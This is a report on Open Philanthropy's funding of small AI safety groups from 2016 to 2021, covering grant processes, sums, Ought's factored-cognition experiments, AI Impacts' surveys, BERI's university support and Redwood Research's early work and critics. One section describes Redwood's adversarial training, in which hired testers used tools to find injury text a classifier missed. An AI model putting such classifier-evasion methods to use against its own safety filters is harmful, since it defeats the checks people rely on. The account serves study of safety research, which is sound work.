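# Open Philanthropy's funding of small AI safety organizations and the talent pipeline, 2016 to 2021

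## How did Open Philanthropy choose and fund small AI safety groups?

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organization in San Francisco that researches causes and recommends grants for wealthy donors to make. Starting in 2015, it was an early funder of AI safety, the research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Between 2016 and 2021 it supported several small groups. Ought, AI Impacts and Redwood Research did research, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) supplied staff and services to university researchers, and 80,000 Hours gave career advice. Some, including Ought and Redwood, were new when Open Philanthropy first funded them.

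Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion.

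Good Ventures paid for most of the grants, and Open Philanthropy "recommended" them. Helen Toner explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* (2016) that most of the money since mid-2015 had come from a donor-advised fund, an account that another charity holds. In legal terms, "recommended" meant that Open Philanthropy proposed each grant and the other charity could accept or refuse it.

### The field in 2015 and 2016

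Very few people worked on AI safety when Open Philanthropy first examined it. Its short 2015 survey of the area, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed five organizations. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had an annual budget of about $1 million, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California had raised $1,237,557 in 2014. The other three, at Cambridge, at Stanford and in Boston, were too new to have figures. Elon Musk had just promised $10 million to the one in Boston, the Future of Life Institute, to pass on to researchers. About 300 applicants requested nearly $100 million in total, so funding was scarcer than interested researchers.

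In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. He gave his reasons in a second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also noted that most of the existing organizations had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and that few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning.

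His main doubt was whether anyone could do useful work so far ahead of the technology. Part of his answer was that philanthropy is good at slow support for growing fields, which meant backing groups "based largely on their leadership and mission, rather than immediate plans for impact." Daniel Dewey, the program officer who handled many of the grants that followed, said in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that growing the field might not be the right strategy, but that it at least gave the funder something to measure.

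### Types of grant

Most of the money for small groups came as general support, which a recipient may spend on anything within its mission. A typical example is Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, a $1,593,333 grant not tied to any project. A project grant instead pays for one named activity. In January 2019, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for BERI to hire machine learning engineers to work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley.

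A program officer could also make small "discretionary" grants, which went through a much shorter approval process. The categories overlap. Open Philanthropy described its 2018 grant of $100,000 for AI Impacts as discretionary, as a renewal (an extension of earlier support) and as general support. The money went through MIRI. Groups with no legal status of their own commonly receive grants this way, through a registered charity, called a fiscal sponsor, that administers the money.

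The difference between general support and project money matters a lot to a new organization, because its main cost is salaries and its plans are likely to change within a year. A project grant commits it to work it chose before it knew much, and may not cover bookkeeping or the founder's pay. General support lets it hire first and adjust later, but the funder gives up some control because there is no agreed piece of work to check the spending against.

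According to Toner, one kind of grant that Open Philanthropy found especially attractive went to a strong person or organization with a reasonable idea and too little money. If the people were good enough, staff did not worry much about whether the idea seemed strong. They treated the idea as "mostly evidence that [the grantees] don't have all the funding they can productively use."

### From first contact to renewal

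Open Philanthropy often learned of funding opportunities from others in the field. It generally did not ask for applications at this time, and its staff wrote the grant summaries themselves. Toner presented this as a way to save recipients work, and it surely did. It also left founders whom nobody in the network knew with no obvious way to be considered for a grant.

Each possible grant had a grant investigator, the employee who examined it and made the case for it. Toner described the steps as follows:

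1. The investigator collected basic facts without taking much of the group's time: what the money would buy, what a smaller or larger sum would achieve, who else might pay, and what could go wrong.
2. If the grant still looked promising, the investigator asked colleagues for permission to express "strong interest." Only then did the group have to put serious time into the discussion.
3. The investigator and the group settled the details, and the investigator answered concerns from senior staff.
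4. Senior program staff or members of the leadership team gave the final sign-off. Sometimes another employee questioned the case intensively, but had no veto.

In March 2017 Toner added a rule that senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of a program officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% was discretionary and needed only basic checks. An officer with $10 million to give could therefore put up to $5 million into grants that senior staff were not convinced by.

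Open Philanthropy's process gave a lot of weight to individual investigators, and in AI safety the investigator was often Dewey. He investigated the 2018 and 2019 grants to Ought, the 2018 grant to AI Impacts, and the first three grants to BERI. Toner defended having few decision-makers, arguing that when many people must understand the case for a grant, the case tends to become simpler and safer. The risk is that the field comes to share one person's blind spots.

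Technical advisers supplied some of the expertise that Open Philanthropy's staff lacked. In 2015 the main advisers on AI were Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Paul Christiano advised on Ought's first grant, and Open Philanthropy listed his enthusiasm among its reasons for making it. Christiano was also giving Ought his own money at the time, so his advice was well informed but not impartial.

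By August 2019, Open Philanthropy had gathered its internal guidance into a list. In *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant*, Levine (2019) told investigators to consider a group's leadership, the grant's size, duration and cost-effectiveness, their own reservations, and predictions of how the grant would turn out.

Open Philanthropy did little follow-up on its grants. Ought could expect a yearly phone call and a look at its published work, and Dewey leaned strongly toward renewal if the research impressed him and the advisers. Open Philanthropy had at first expected to publish a thorough review of every grant. In *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, Davis (2018) explained that it changed its mind because it practiced "hits-based" giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes, so detailed proof that a recipient had spent money as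 planned had limited value.

### Two exploratory grants

Open Philanthropy was at its most tentative in two small grants from 2016. The first was $100,000 in general support for the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy already knew the institute well because it had attended the institute's 2015 conference on AI safety and added $1,186,000 to the research competition that Musk's donation funded. The conference had impressed the staff more than the institute's plans for 2016 did, and Open Philanthropy published its reservations along with its reasons for making the grant.

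The institute wanted to run a news service, at about $150,000 a year for two staff. Based on what the institute had written so far, Open Philanthropy doubted that the service would improve press coverage. The institute also planned a $100,000 campaign to persuade universities and cities not to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy guessed that a successful campaign would have only a weak effect on nuclear policy. It was more positive about a second AI conference and about paying for researchers to travel to machine learning meetings.

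Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway, partly to find out whether the institute could work well on subjects other than AI. Staff planned to talk to the institute every three to six months for a year and then consider renewal. They wrote down questions to ask, such as whether any university had shown interest in divestment. They also thought it fairly likely that the institute could raise most or all of the money from other donors with similar values, so the $100,000 may have changed little about what the institute did that year.

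The second grant was nearly twice as large and came with far less explanation. *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) describes Open Philanthropy's $199,000 grant to a digital rights organization for preliminary work on policy questions about AI progress. Open Philanthropy justified the grant in a single sentence, writing that Peter Eckersley, who would lead the work, had a suitable background in technology policy and advocacy. The decision rested on confidence in one person, much as Karnofsky had said such grants would.

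### The Committee for Effective Altruism Support

As some recipients grew, Open Philanthropy found it hard to decide how much each should get. From early 2019, it had a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers set the grant sizes for a number of its largest recipients in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that members read material from the organizations and met to discuss it. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the organizations, with the option of saving some for later, and each organization received the average of the amounts members chose for it. If three members chose $1 million, $1.5 million and $2.3 million for an organization, it received $1.6 million.

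Open Philanthropy used averages rather than majority votes or consensus to leave room for individual judgment. An enthusiast could raise a group's grant without persuading the others, while a skeptic could lower it but not block it.

Open Philanthropy said it needed the experiment because it was not overseeing and vetting these recipients as much as it would have liked, even though it supplied so much of their funding. It also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. Small donors who gave to a group because Open Philanthropy did may therefore have relied on less vetting than they assumed.

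When Open Philanthropy made its third grant to Ought, in January 2020, it named the committee as grant investigator and said the "aggregated judgments" of the committee's members had determined the amount. It referred readers to its earlier write-ups for the pros and cons. It used nearly the same wording when it announced a $1,755,921 grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a community-building charity, in 2019, and for two later grants to the charity totaling $7.5 million. An average is hard to explain further, because members can arrive at similar sums for quite different reasons.

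Open Philanthropy published much less about its 2020 grant to Ought than about its 2018 grant, even though the later one was three times as large. When it gave Ought $525,000 in 2018, it published the arguments for the grant, a budget, a list of follow-up questions and the conditions for renewal, whereas in 2020 it published a few lines.

The committee was only part of the reason Open Philanthropy explained these grants so briefly. Open Philanthropy had already decided that explaining every decision almost completely was the wrong goal for an organization whose main task was to give well. Toner wrote that, from March 2017, it would keep detailed write-ups mainly for grants that were larger, more controversial or more interesting to readers. It did not always follow this policy. Dewey, not a committee, investigated Ought's second grant, $1 million in November 2019, and the write-up was about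 two sentences long. In 2021 Open Philanthropy announced $9,420,000 for Redwood Research, again with a named investigator and no committee, and described what Redwood did but not why it deserved the money.

Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and handed its work to two permanent teams.

### The sums

The table covers grants for AI safety and career advice from 2016 to 2021. A grant that passed through another charity appears once, under the group that used the money if that group has its own row.

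| Recipient | First grant | Number of grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | $32,000 (December 2016) | 3 | $182,000 |
| BERI | $403,890 (July 2017) | 8 | $2,283,890 |
| Ought | $525,000 (May 2018) | 3 | $3,118,333 |
| Redwood Research | 2021 (only a combined sum is public) | 4 | $9,420,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | $1,125,000 (2017) | 4 | $9,888,087 |
| *For scale: Effective Ventures Foundation, event venue* | *$23,212,677 (2021)* | *1* | *$23,212,677* |

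The totals for AI Impacts and 80,000 Hours come from Open Philanthropy's grant lists. Good Ventures lists two grants to Redwood worth $8,790,000, which is $630,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure. The larger figure may include grants that Good Ventures did not pay for.

BERI's total is harder to calculate because BERI often handled money for other people's projects. Three grants totaling $1,358,890 supported its work with CHAI. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — General Support* lists another $150,000, and its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Standards* lists $300,000. The remaining three grants, all from 2021, were $195,000 for a research training program, $70,000 for an AI competition and $210,000 for student fellowships. The fellowship grant appears in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which copies the funder's text. The total excludes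 Open Philanthropy's $451,571 for biosecurity work. It also excludes $450,000 that BERI passed on to a separate research group, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support*.

The five recipients together received about $24.9 million over six years. Open Philanthropy recommended almost as much in one grant for an event venue to a British charity that housed several effective altruism projects. AI Impacts, BERI and Ought together received $5.6 million, less than a quarter of the venue grant.

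## What did the grants to Ought, AI Impacts and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative make possible?

Open Philanthropy had given these three groups $5.6 million by the end of 2021. Ought used its share to hire a team to test a new research idea. AI Impacts kept a few people working on forecasts of AI progress, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative employed engineers and assistants for university researchers.

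### Ought and factored cognition

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded Ought to find ways for machine learning to help people think. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* explains the reasons for the first grant, $525,000 in May 2018. Staff considered the research important for AI safety and neglected. They trusted the judgment of Christiano, whose ideas Ought was testing, and thought Stuhlmüller would notice problems and change his plans. They also saw "minor indications" that Ought was well run, such as a place in a Stanford start-up accelerator. Stuhlmüller had built and tested some prototypes by then, but staff did not base their case on any research result.

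Ought planned to use the money to hire up to four people by 2020: a web developer, a research engineer, an operations manager and another researcher. Open Philanthropy expected the money, together with Christiano's gift, to last one to three years, depending on how quickly Ought hired. Staff did not expect many academic papers and said they would treat any as a bonus.

Ought studied "factored cognition," which means splitting a hard question into smaller questions for separate people or AI models to answer, each seeing little of the whole. For example, to find out whether a 500-page contract contains a hidden, costly obligation, a different helper could check each clause, others could compare pairs of clauses, and another could combine the answers without reading the contract.

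The method matters for AI safety because AI systems may give answers that are too long or too technical for any one person to check. People may still be able to supervise such systems if they can break the checking into small enough steps. Christiano also wanted to use the method in training. A person would answer a question with the help of several copies of a model, each working on part of the question, and a new model would learn to imitate the combined result. Repeating this might produce very capable systems that still reason in ways people accept.

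Ought's approach depends on whether small pieces of thinking add up to good answers. Ought could test this with volunteers and paid participants long before AI models were good enough to take part. It first asked groups to produce answers from scratch, but the number of sub-questions became extremely large. In 2019 it switched to a task that looked easier, checking arguments that someone else had written.

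### An experiment with film reviews

In one experiment, participants judged claims about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. Ought (2020) described the procedure:

1. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, for example that the film took a progressive view of gender relations.
2. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using supporting subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against the argument.
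3. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four judges rated every step.
4. Ought accepted the claim only if every step passed, so a single weak step was enough to reject it.

Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges rated the longest arguments, which had about four steps, the method accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true. It classified 69% of the claims correctly but rejected more than half of the true ones.

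The 69% figure overstates the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. The settings determined how to combine the judges' estimates and how high the combined estimate had to be for a step to pass. With two other settings that Ought reported, accuracy fell to 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method "brittle." Ought also could not show that longer arguments worked better than short ones, as they would have to for factored cognition to handle very hard questions.

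Some of the mistakes point to a deeper difficulty with factored cognition, which needs each piece to make sense without the whole. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats," and only the rest of the review made it clear that they were immature adults. The second expert could not find a short quotation that corrected the impression, because the meaning was spread over the whole review. Ought thought that larger arguments and rebuttals in the experts' own words would help, but had not tried them.

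### From experiments to Elicit

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to Ought of $1,000,000 over two years in November 2019 and another of $1,593,333 in January 2020, the month Ought published the film review results. Together, the two grants were nearly five times the size of Open Philanthropy's first grant to Ought.

Ought had planned to spend about $2.5 million in 2020 but spent about $1.2 million, partly because it hired more slowly than expected and partly because it stopped its experiments with human participants. It worked for a while on forecasting tools, then began building a research assistant on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released that year. Because the grants were for general support, Ought could spend the remaining money on the new plan.

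The research assistant became Elicit, which finds scientific papers and extracts and organizes information from them. Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2018)* lists a $5 million grant from the Future Fund in May 2022 to build Elicit, more than Open Philanthropy's three grants combined. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed the Future Fund until the exchange went bankrupt that November.

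In September 2023 Ought turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose. Ought sold it the intellectual property, moved most of the staff there and kept a stake in the company (Ought, 2023). A board made up of Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt approved the sale with the help of lawyers and an outside valuation. Ought described the three as independent because they had no conflicting interests in the new company, though Christiano was an early donor to Ought and Evans had worked on its film review experiment.

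Philanthropy had in effect paid for the first years of Elicit, a successful start-up that announced $9 million in seed investment and said that more than 200,000 researchers used its product every month.

The grants' effect on AI safety is less clear. Ought had told Open Philanthropy in 2018 that it expected to move toward applications, and the change was the kind of adjustment staff had hoped Stuhlmüller would make. Elicit still divides complicated research tasks into simpler steps that a user can check. But a tool that speeds up research helps people who build more powerful AI as well as people who try to make it safe, and Elicit named OpenAI among the companies whose researchers used it. The experiments were closer to the original purpose, and their result was informative but discouraging.

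### AI Impacts

AI Impacts operated on much less, spending about $90,000 on two part-time employees in 2018. Katja Grace and Christiano founded it in 2014 to study questions such as when AI might match human abilities and how suddenly that might happen.

Open Philanthropy first gave AI Impacts $32,000 in December 2016. It gave another $100,000 over two years in June 2018 and $50,000 in November 2020, both through MIRI, AI Impacts' fiscal sponsor. The 2018 grant provided $50,000 a year, which would have covered more than half of AI Impacts' costs at its 2018 rate of spending. AI Impacts then hired more staff and spent about $316,000 in 2019, so the grant covered about a sixth of that year's costs.

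AI Impacts did not stay that size. Several researchers left, and for most of 2021 it had only one or two people. It planned to grow and wanted to spend $650,000 in 2022, but at the end of 2021 it had about $340,000 in cash and pledges, enough for roughly six months at that rate.

The 2020 grant was unusual because its investigators, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, were Open Philanthropy researchers writing their own long reports on the future of AI. They were well placed to judge AI Impacts' work and were probably among its most interested readers.

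AI Impacts published much of its work on web pages that the staff kept updating, which makes it hard to count or compare with academic papers. In one large project, the staff searched history for times when a technology suddenly jumped far ahead of its previous trend, and found ten, in areas such as construction, travel and weapons. Such cases help researchers estimate how much warning people might get before a sudden advance in AI. In another project, the staff measured how long computers took to get from beginner to champion level at games such as chess and Go.

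AI Impacts is best known for its surveys of AI researchers. In May and June 2016, Grace and her colleagues asked people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast of the 352 people who answered gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to AI Impacts half a year after the survey, so the grant cannot have paid for collecting the answers. At most it helped with the analysis, which appeared in 2017.

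AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and again in 2023, with 2,778 respondents. The 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 forecast. But the answers depended heavily on the wording. When respondents in 2023 were asked nearly the same question, when all human occupations could be fully automated, the 50% date was 2116. The surveys are therefore better evidence of researchers' uncertainty than of when any particular advance will arrive.

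Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts far more after 2021 than before. Its *AI Impacts — General Support* describes a grant of $364,893 in June 2022, the summer of the second survey. Open Philanthropy also gave $345,000 for an expert survey, nearly twice the total of the first three grants, and $620,000 over two years for general support in 2023. The early grants helped a very small group continue until Open Philanthropy was ready to fund it on a larger scale.

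### BERI and the universities

Academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support, as Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* explains, and BERI's work started from this problem. A professor with a large grant may still struggle to hire a programmer for four months, because the university has its own job categories, pay scales and purchasing rules.

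An outside charity can avoid much of this. The research group tells BERI what it needs, and BERI hires the person or buys the equipment. The person works with the researchers every day, but BERI employs them and handles the contract and pay.

Open Philanthropy's first grant to BERI, $403,890 in July 2017, paid for this kind of help at CHAI, the Berkeley center that the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the year before. BERI had already provided CHAI with web development and help with events. It planned to hire research engineers, software developers or illustrators as CHAI needed them. Part of the grant supported BERI's own core staff, who recruited these workers and worked with CHAI.

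The grants soon shifted from office support toward research. After the January 2019 grant for machine learning engineers, Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 in November 2019, which funded one year of work by machine learning researchers BERI had hired and two years of other support for CHAI.

CHAI was not generally short of money. Open Philanthropy gave it about $12 million directly in 2021, almost nine times what it gave BERI for the collaboration over the whole period. The grants to BERI were useful because they paid for things that CHAI would have found hard to buy with its own money.

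BERI also wanted to serve other universities. It had originally made grants as well, mostly with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but stopped in 2019 to concentrate on helping researchers. In January 2020 Open Philanthropy gave it $150,000 in general support to establish new collaborations. BERI took on six groups for a trial that year. By the end of 2021 it had five main collaborations, two of which had begun as trials, and ten further trials at places including Cornell, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

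BERI chose its partners with some care, then agreed to almost any lawful request they made. This let it act quickly, and it made the value of its work depend almost entirely on the researchers it served. Outsiders cannot easily measure that value, because BERI did not insist on credit and many papers it supported do not mention it.

In 2021 BERI also handled money for a Stanford summer fellowship and the MATS training program, and Open Philanthropy paired its AI standards grant with one to Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

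Open Philanthropy later expanded the model, recommending $1,126,160 for BERI to help CHAI set up its own computing cluster, buy computing time and hire a part-time administrator for the machines. It gave another $500,000 over two years for CHAI's interns. Other grants were small, such as $30,000 over three years for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's research group. By October 2023 BERI was running an application program for university researchers. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program* lists a $70,000 grant to enlarge it, for services "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels."

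### Who else paid

The table compares Open Philanthropy's grants with what each group spent, using the groups' own year-end estimates. The shares are approximate because the groups did not spend every grant in the year they received it.

| Group | Period | Spending | Open Philanthropy grants | Grants as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | 2018–2021 | $4.3 million | $3.1 million | 73% |
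| AI Impacts | 2018–2021 | $0.93 million | $0.15 million | 16% |
| BERI | 2019–2021 | $8.6 million | $1.9 million | 22% |

Ought depended less on Open Philanthropy than it appears to, because it raised much more than it spent. At the end of 2021 it still had about $3.8 million in cash and pledges, which means it had raised roughly $8.1 million in all. Open Philanthropy had provided a little under 40% of that. Longterm Wiki lists $702,000 from other funders in these years, most of it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money. The remaining sum of around $4 million came from Christiano and from donors who do not appear in the list.

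Open Philanthropy's funding mattered more to Ought at the beginning than it did later. In late 2018 Ought had enough money for about six months, had budgeted about $1 million for the next year, and had applied to Open Philanthropy to renew its grant. Without the 2019 and 2020 grants, it would have had to find other donors quickly or stay much smaller, and it might not have lasted until language models made Elicit possible.

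AI Impacts was more financially secure at that time, with more than $400,000 at the end of 2018, over four times what it had spent that year. Its supporters included the Future of Humanity Institute and Adam Gleave, who had won a "donor lottery", in which people pool their donations and one of them, drawn at random, decides where all the money goes. Gleave was impressed by the research but doubted that the group could grow, and its difficulties in 2020 and 2021 suggest that his doubt was reasonable.

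BERI's main early backer was Tallinn. BERI's 2019 spending may include about $1.6 million in grants that it made with his money, and without these Open Philanthropy's share would be about 27%. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from people in effective altruism, gave BERI $250,000 in 2021. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists larger sums from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $750,200 in 2020 and $703,000 in 2021. That foundation manages accounts for many donors, so some of this money could have come from Open Philanthropy.

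## Why did Redwood Research receive millions in its first year, and what came of it?

Redwood Research received more from Open Philanthropy in 2021, its first year, than Ought, AI Impacts and BERI together had received by then. Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris and Bill Zito ran the lab in Berkeley. Thomas, the chief executive, had a doctorate in physics and had published some machine learning papers. Shlegeris, who led the technical work, was a software engineer who had spent two years as a researcher at MIRI. By October 2021 the lab had ten staff.

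Redwood worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Its leaders planned to collect promising ideas from theorists, hire engineers to test them, and manage the work. If Redwood solved the practical problems with a method first, the companies building the most powerful AI could adopt it with little effort. The leaders also wanted the field to grow. They guessed that about 100 people worked on alignment because they feared an existential catastrophe, and imagined that number growing to 1,000, with half at specialist organizations like Redwood.

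The board had three members: Thomas, Paul Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky. Christiano had also proposed one of Redwood's first projects.

Open Philanthropy described Redwood and its goals in a single sentence when it announced the four grants, totaling $9,420,000. It named Nick Beckstead as grant investigator but did not publish its reasoning, though it had done so for a 2018 grant to Ought that was one-eighteenth the size. It also did not mention that Karnofsky sat on Redwood's board.

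Redwood had no research results to judge, so the grants relied on confidence in its founders. Several well-known people in the field vouched for them. Christiano thought there was a good chance that Redwood would significantly increase the amount of useful applied alignment work, and Ajeya Cotra praised the team's software engineering. Christiano sat on Redwood's board and Cotra worked for its funder, so neither was independent.

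### The injury project

Redwood first tried to make a language model that would continue pieces of fan fiction without ever describing an injury. Injuries stood in for a catastrophic action that a future AI system must never take. People recognize an injury easily, but it is hard to define with a formal rule. The method, called adversarial training, worked roughly like this:

1. A language model trained on fiction suggested a continuation of a passage.
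2. A second model, the classifier, judged whether the continuation described an injury. If it did, the system threw the continuation away.
3. People whom Redwood had hired looked for injuries that the classifier would miss, some of them using software tools built for the purpose.
4. Redwood added the missed injuries to the training examples, trained the classifier again and repeated the search.

Redwood mainly wanted to remove mistakes that the classifier was capable of avoiding, rather than those caused by a lack of knowledge. For example, a classifier might miss the terrible injury implied by "his mitochondria were liberated" because recognizing it requires some biology.

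The classifier could also be too strict. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Redwood's paper on the project, gives examples of harmless text that all four classifiers rejected. One is a sentence about a cracked mirror, which came after a passage where something cut the narrator's face. Such mistakes were minor compared with missed injuries, because the system could suggest another continuation.

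Redwood had hoped to show for the first time that a deep learning system could avoid a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability. In September 2022 its staff wrote that they had fallen well short. They still found injuries in randomly sampled passages, an easier test than passages written to fool the classifier. Training did make deliberate attacks harder. One project member recalled defeating a comparable Meta classifier by hand in about ten minutes, but needing Redwood's special tools to defeat Redwood's own.

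In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (January 2026), Shlegeris discussed these years with Ryan Greenblatt, who had joined around the end of 2021. Shlegeris said the project had gone "kind of surprisingly badly" and had influenced little later work. All of Redwood's technical staff, six or more people, had worked on it for the first six months, and four continued after that. He wished they had begun with a one-month project, on the assumption that their first attempt would be poor.

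Shlegeris also regretted how Redwood had presented the results. The first version of the paper made the project sound more successful than it was, and Redwood later apologized. Redwood was competing for staff with Anthropic, a new AI company, at the time, and he had felt pressure to look strong and competent. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper.

### Interpretability

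In late 2021, before these problems were clear to them, Redwood's leaders moved some staff to interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. One team studied how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with the right name, "Anna", and traced the behavior to a group of the model's components.

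Redwood also developed causal scrubbing, a way to score such explanations. Researchers swap out whatever should not matter if the explanation is right, then check whether the model behaves as before. When Redwood scored explanations that researchers had proposed over the years, the results were unimpressive. Greenblatt meanwhile examined how small models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He found many overlapping rules of thumb and no simple way to summarize them, and he never published most of this work.

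Shlegeris thought Redwood should not have done interpretability research at all. He had chosen it partly because it suited his mathematical strengths, but the work turned out to need other skills more. Greenblatt blamed inexperience, including poor judgment about when to give up on an approach.

Their verdict may be too harsh. Both had moved on to other research when they gave it, and finding that accepted explanations are weak is useful to a young field. In 2023 Thomas called causal scrubbing Redwood's most significant output so far. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Redwood, said it had influenced other groups. Redwood later switched to studying ways to manage the risks of AI systems that act against human interests.

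### Fast growth and a shared office

Redwood planned to double its technical staff every six months. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, it had about six technical staff in mid-2021, about twice as many by January 2022, and about 20 people by mid-2022, including interns. Many of the newcomers were temporary, and others left when the research plans changed.

In 2023 Thomas called this growth Redwood's most important error. Redwood had hired people before it was clear about what kind of research it wanted to produce, and its managers were inexperienced. Karnofsky and Cotra had raised concerns with him several times. He had gone ahead because he feared that waiting for a clearer plan would slow down learning and keep people out of the field.

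Redwood spent much of the money on Constellation rather than on research. Constellation was a shared office of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley, which Redwood ran and whose users included staff of Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Redwood's 2022 tax filing, which Intellispect reproduces, lists Constellation ahead of AI research among its programs. Redwood spent $2.1 million on premises that year, about a sixth of its total spending, and reported 38 employees.

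Because the first grants were for general support, Redwood could spend part of them on the Constellation office. Thomas put the office's share at around a third. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation* describes a separate $3 million grant in June 2023 for the office, which people from roughly 20 organizations used.

Constellation became a separate charity that year. Thomas became its chief executive and remained chair of Redwood's board. Redwood transferred a grant restricted to Constellation and other assets that belonged with it, worth $4,341,360 in total, according to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*.

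### The 2023 critique

In March 2023 a group of critics, two of them technical AI safety researchers, published a long assessment of Redwood. They stayed anonymous because they thought signing it would be professionally unwise. They mainly complained that Redwood had produced little for the roughly $20 million it received from Open Philanthropy. They also criticized its shortage of senior machine learning researchers, its working conditions and its ties to its funder.

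The critics compared Redwood with CHAI, the Berkeley center that BERI served, which had about $3 million a year and 24 research staff. They put Redwood's funding at 3.5 times CHAI's, but that figure included money for Constellation. They estimated that about $14 million was for research over two years, which is roughly 2.3 times CHAI's level. Redwood also paid its junior and mid-level engineers $150,000 to $250,000 a year, while a doctoral student at Berkeley earned about $45,000.

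By the end of 2022, Redwood had spent $15.1 million, including on its Constellation office, and had $10.9 million left, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. If a third of the spending went to Constellation, the research cost about $10 million.

That is still a lot for two papers at major conferences and other work that Redwood had posted only on a forum for alignment researchers or had not published. Thomas agreed that the output was too low. Jacob Steinhardt, by then a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, objected that the critics' method would make any ambitious research program look bad in its early years.

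He also disagreed with them about the injury project. The critics were not surprised that it failed, because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect AI models from deliberate attacks, with little success. They thought a better literature search could have saved time and money. Thomas replied that Redwood had read the relevant papers and consulted experts before starting. Steinhardt thought the problem was well chosen, and that Redwood's mistake was taking too long to notice that its approach wasn't working. Shlegeris's later regrets fit Steinhardt's explanation better than the critics'.

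Redwood had few senior researchers, as its critics said. Its most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which the critics considered comparable to having just finished a doctorate. Several commenters thought the critics overrated formal credentials, and Steinhardt rated Shlegeris above most people with doctorates in the field, though weaker at experiments. One commenter added that senior people were scarce throughout alignment research. Redwood did try to hire senior researchers. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled serious talks with Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah, and Shlegeris thought either would have helped a great deal.

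The complaints about working conditions are harder to assess because the critics withheld details to protect their sources. They described burnout, stressful trial periods and dismissals with little warning. One former worker wrote that they had an awful experience at Redwood, and another had learned from an automated email that their short contract had ended early. An employee of another organization who used Constellation said she felt very comfortable there. Thomas said he felt bad that the rapid growth had contributed to some people having unexpectedly bad experiences.

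### Ties to the funder

The critics suspected that personal connections had made Open Philanthropy less careful with Redwood than it should have been. Karnofsky was on Redwood's board. According to the critics, another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with a different grantmaker. Open Philanthropy also rented space from Redwood at Constellation.

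Thomas did not dispute any of this when he listed his disagreements with the critique, and public records support part of it. Filings on ProPublica show Karnofsky as an unpaid officer from 2021 until November 2023. Cotra was a director by 2023 and stayed until August 2024. Redwood therefore had someone from Open Philanthropy on its board for about three years.

One commenter argued that a funder should have a seat on the board so it can watch over its money. Redwood got some benefit from having Karnofsky on its board. He warned Thomas about growing too fast, and Shlegeris remembered his criticism of the overly positive paper as the most helpful they received. But a director is supposed to act in the charity's interest, and Karnofsky was also helping to lead the organization that decided how much to give Redwood.

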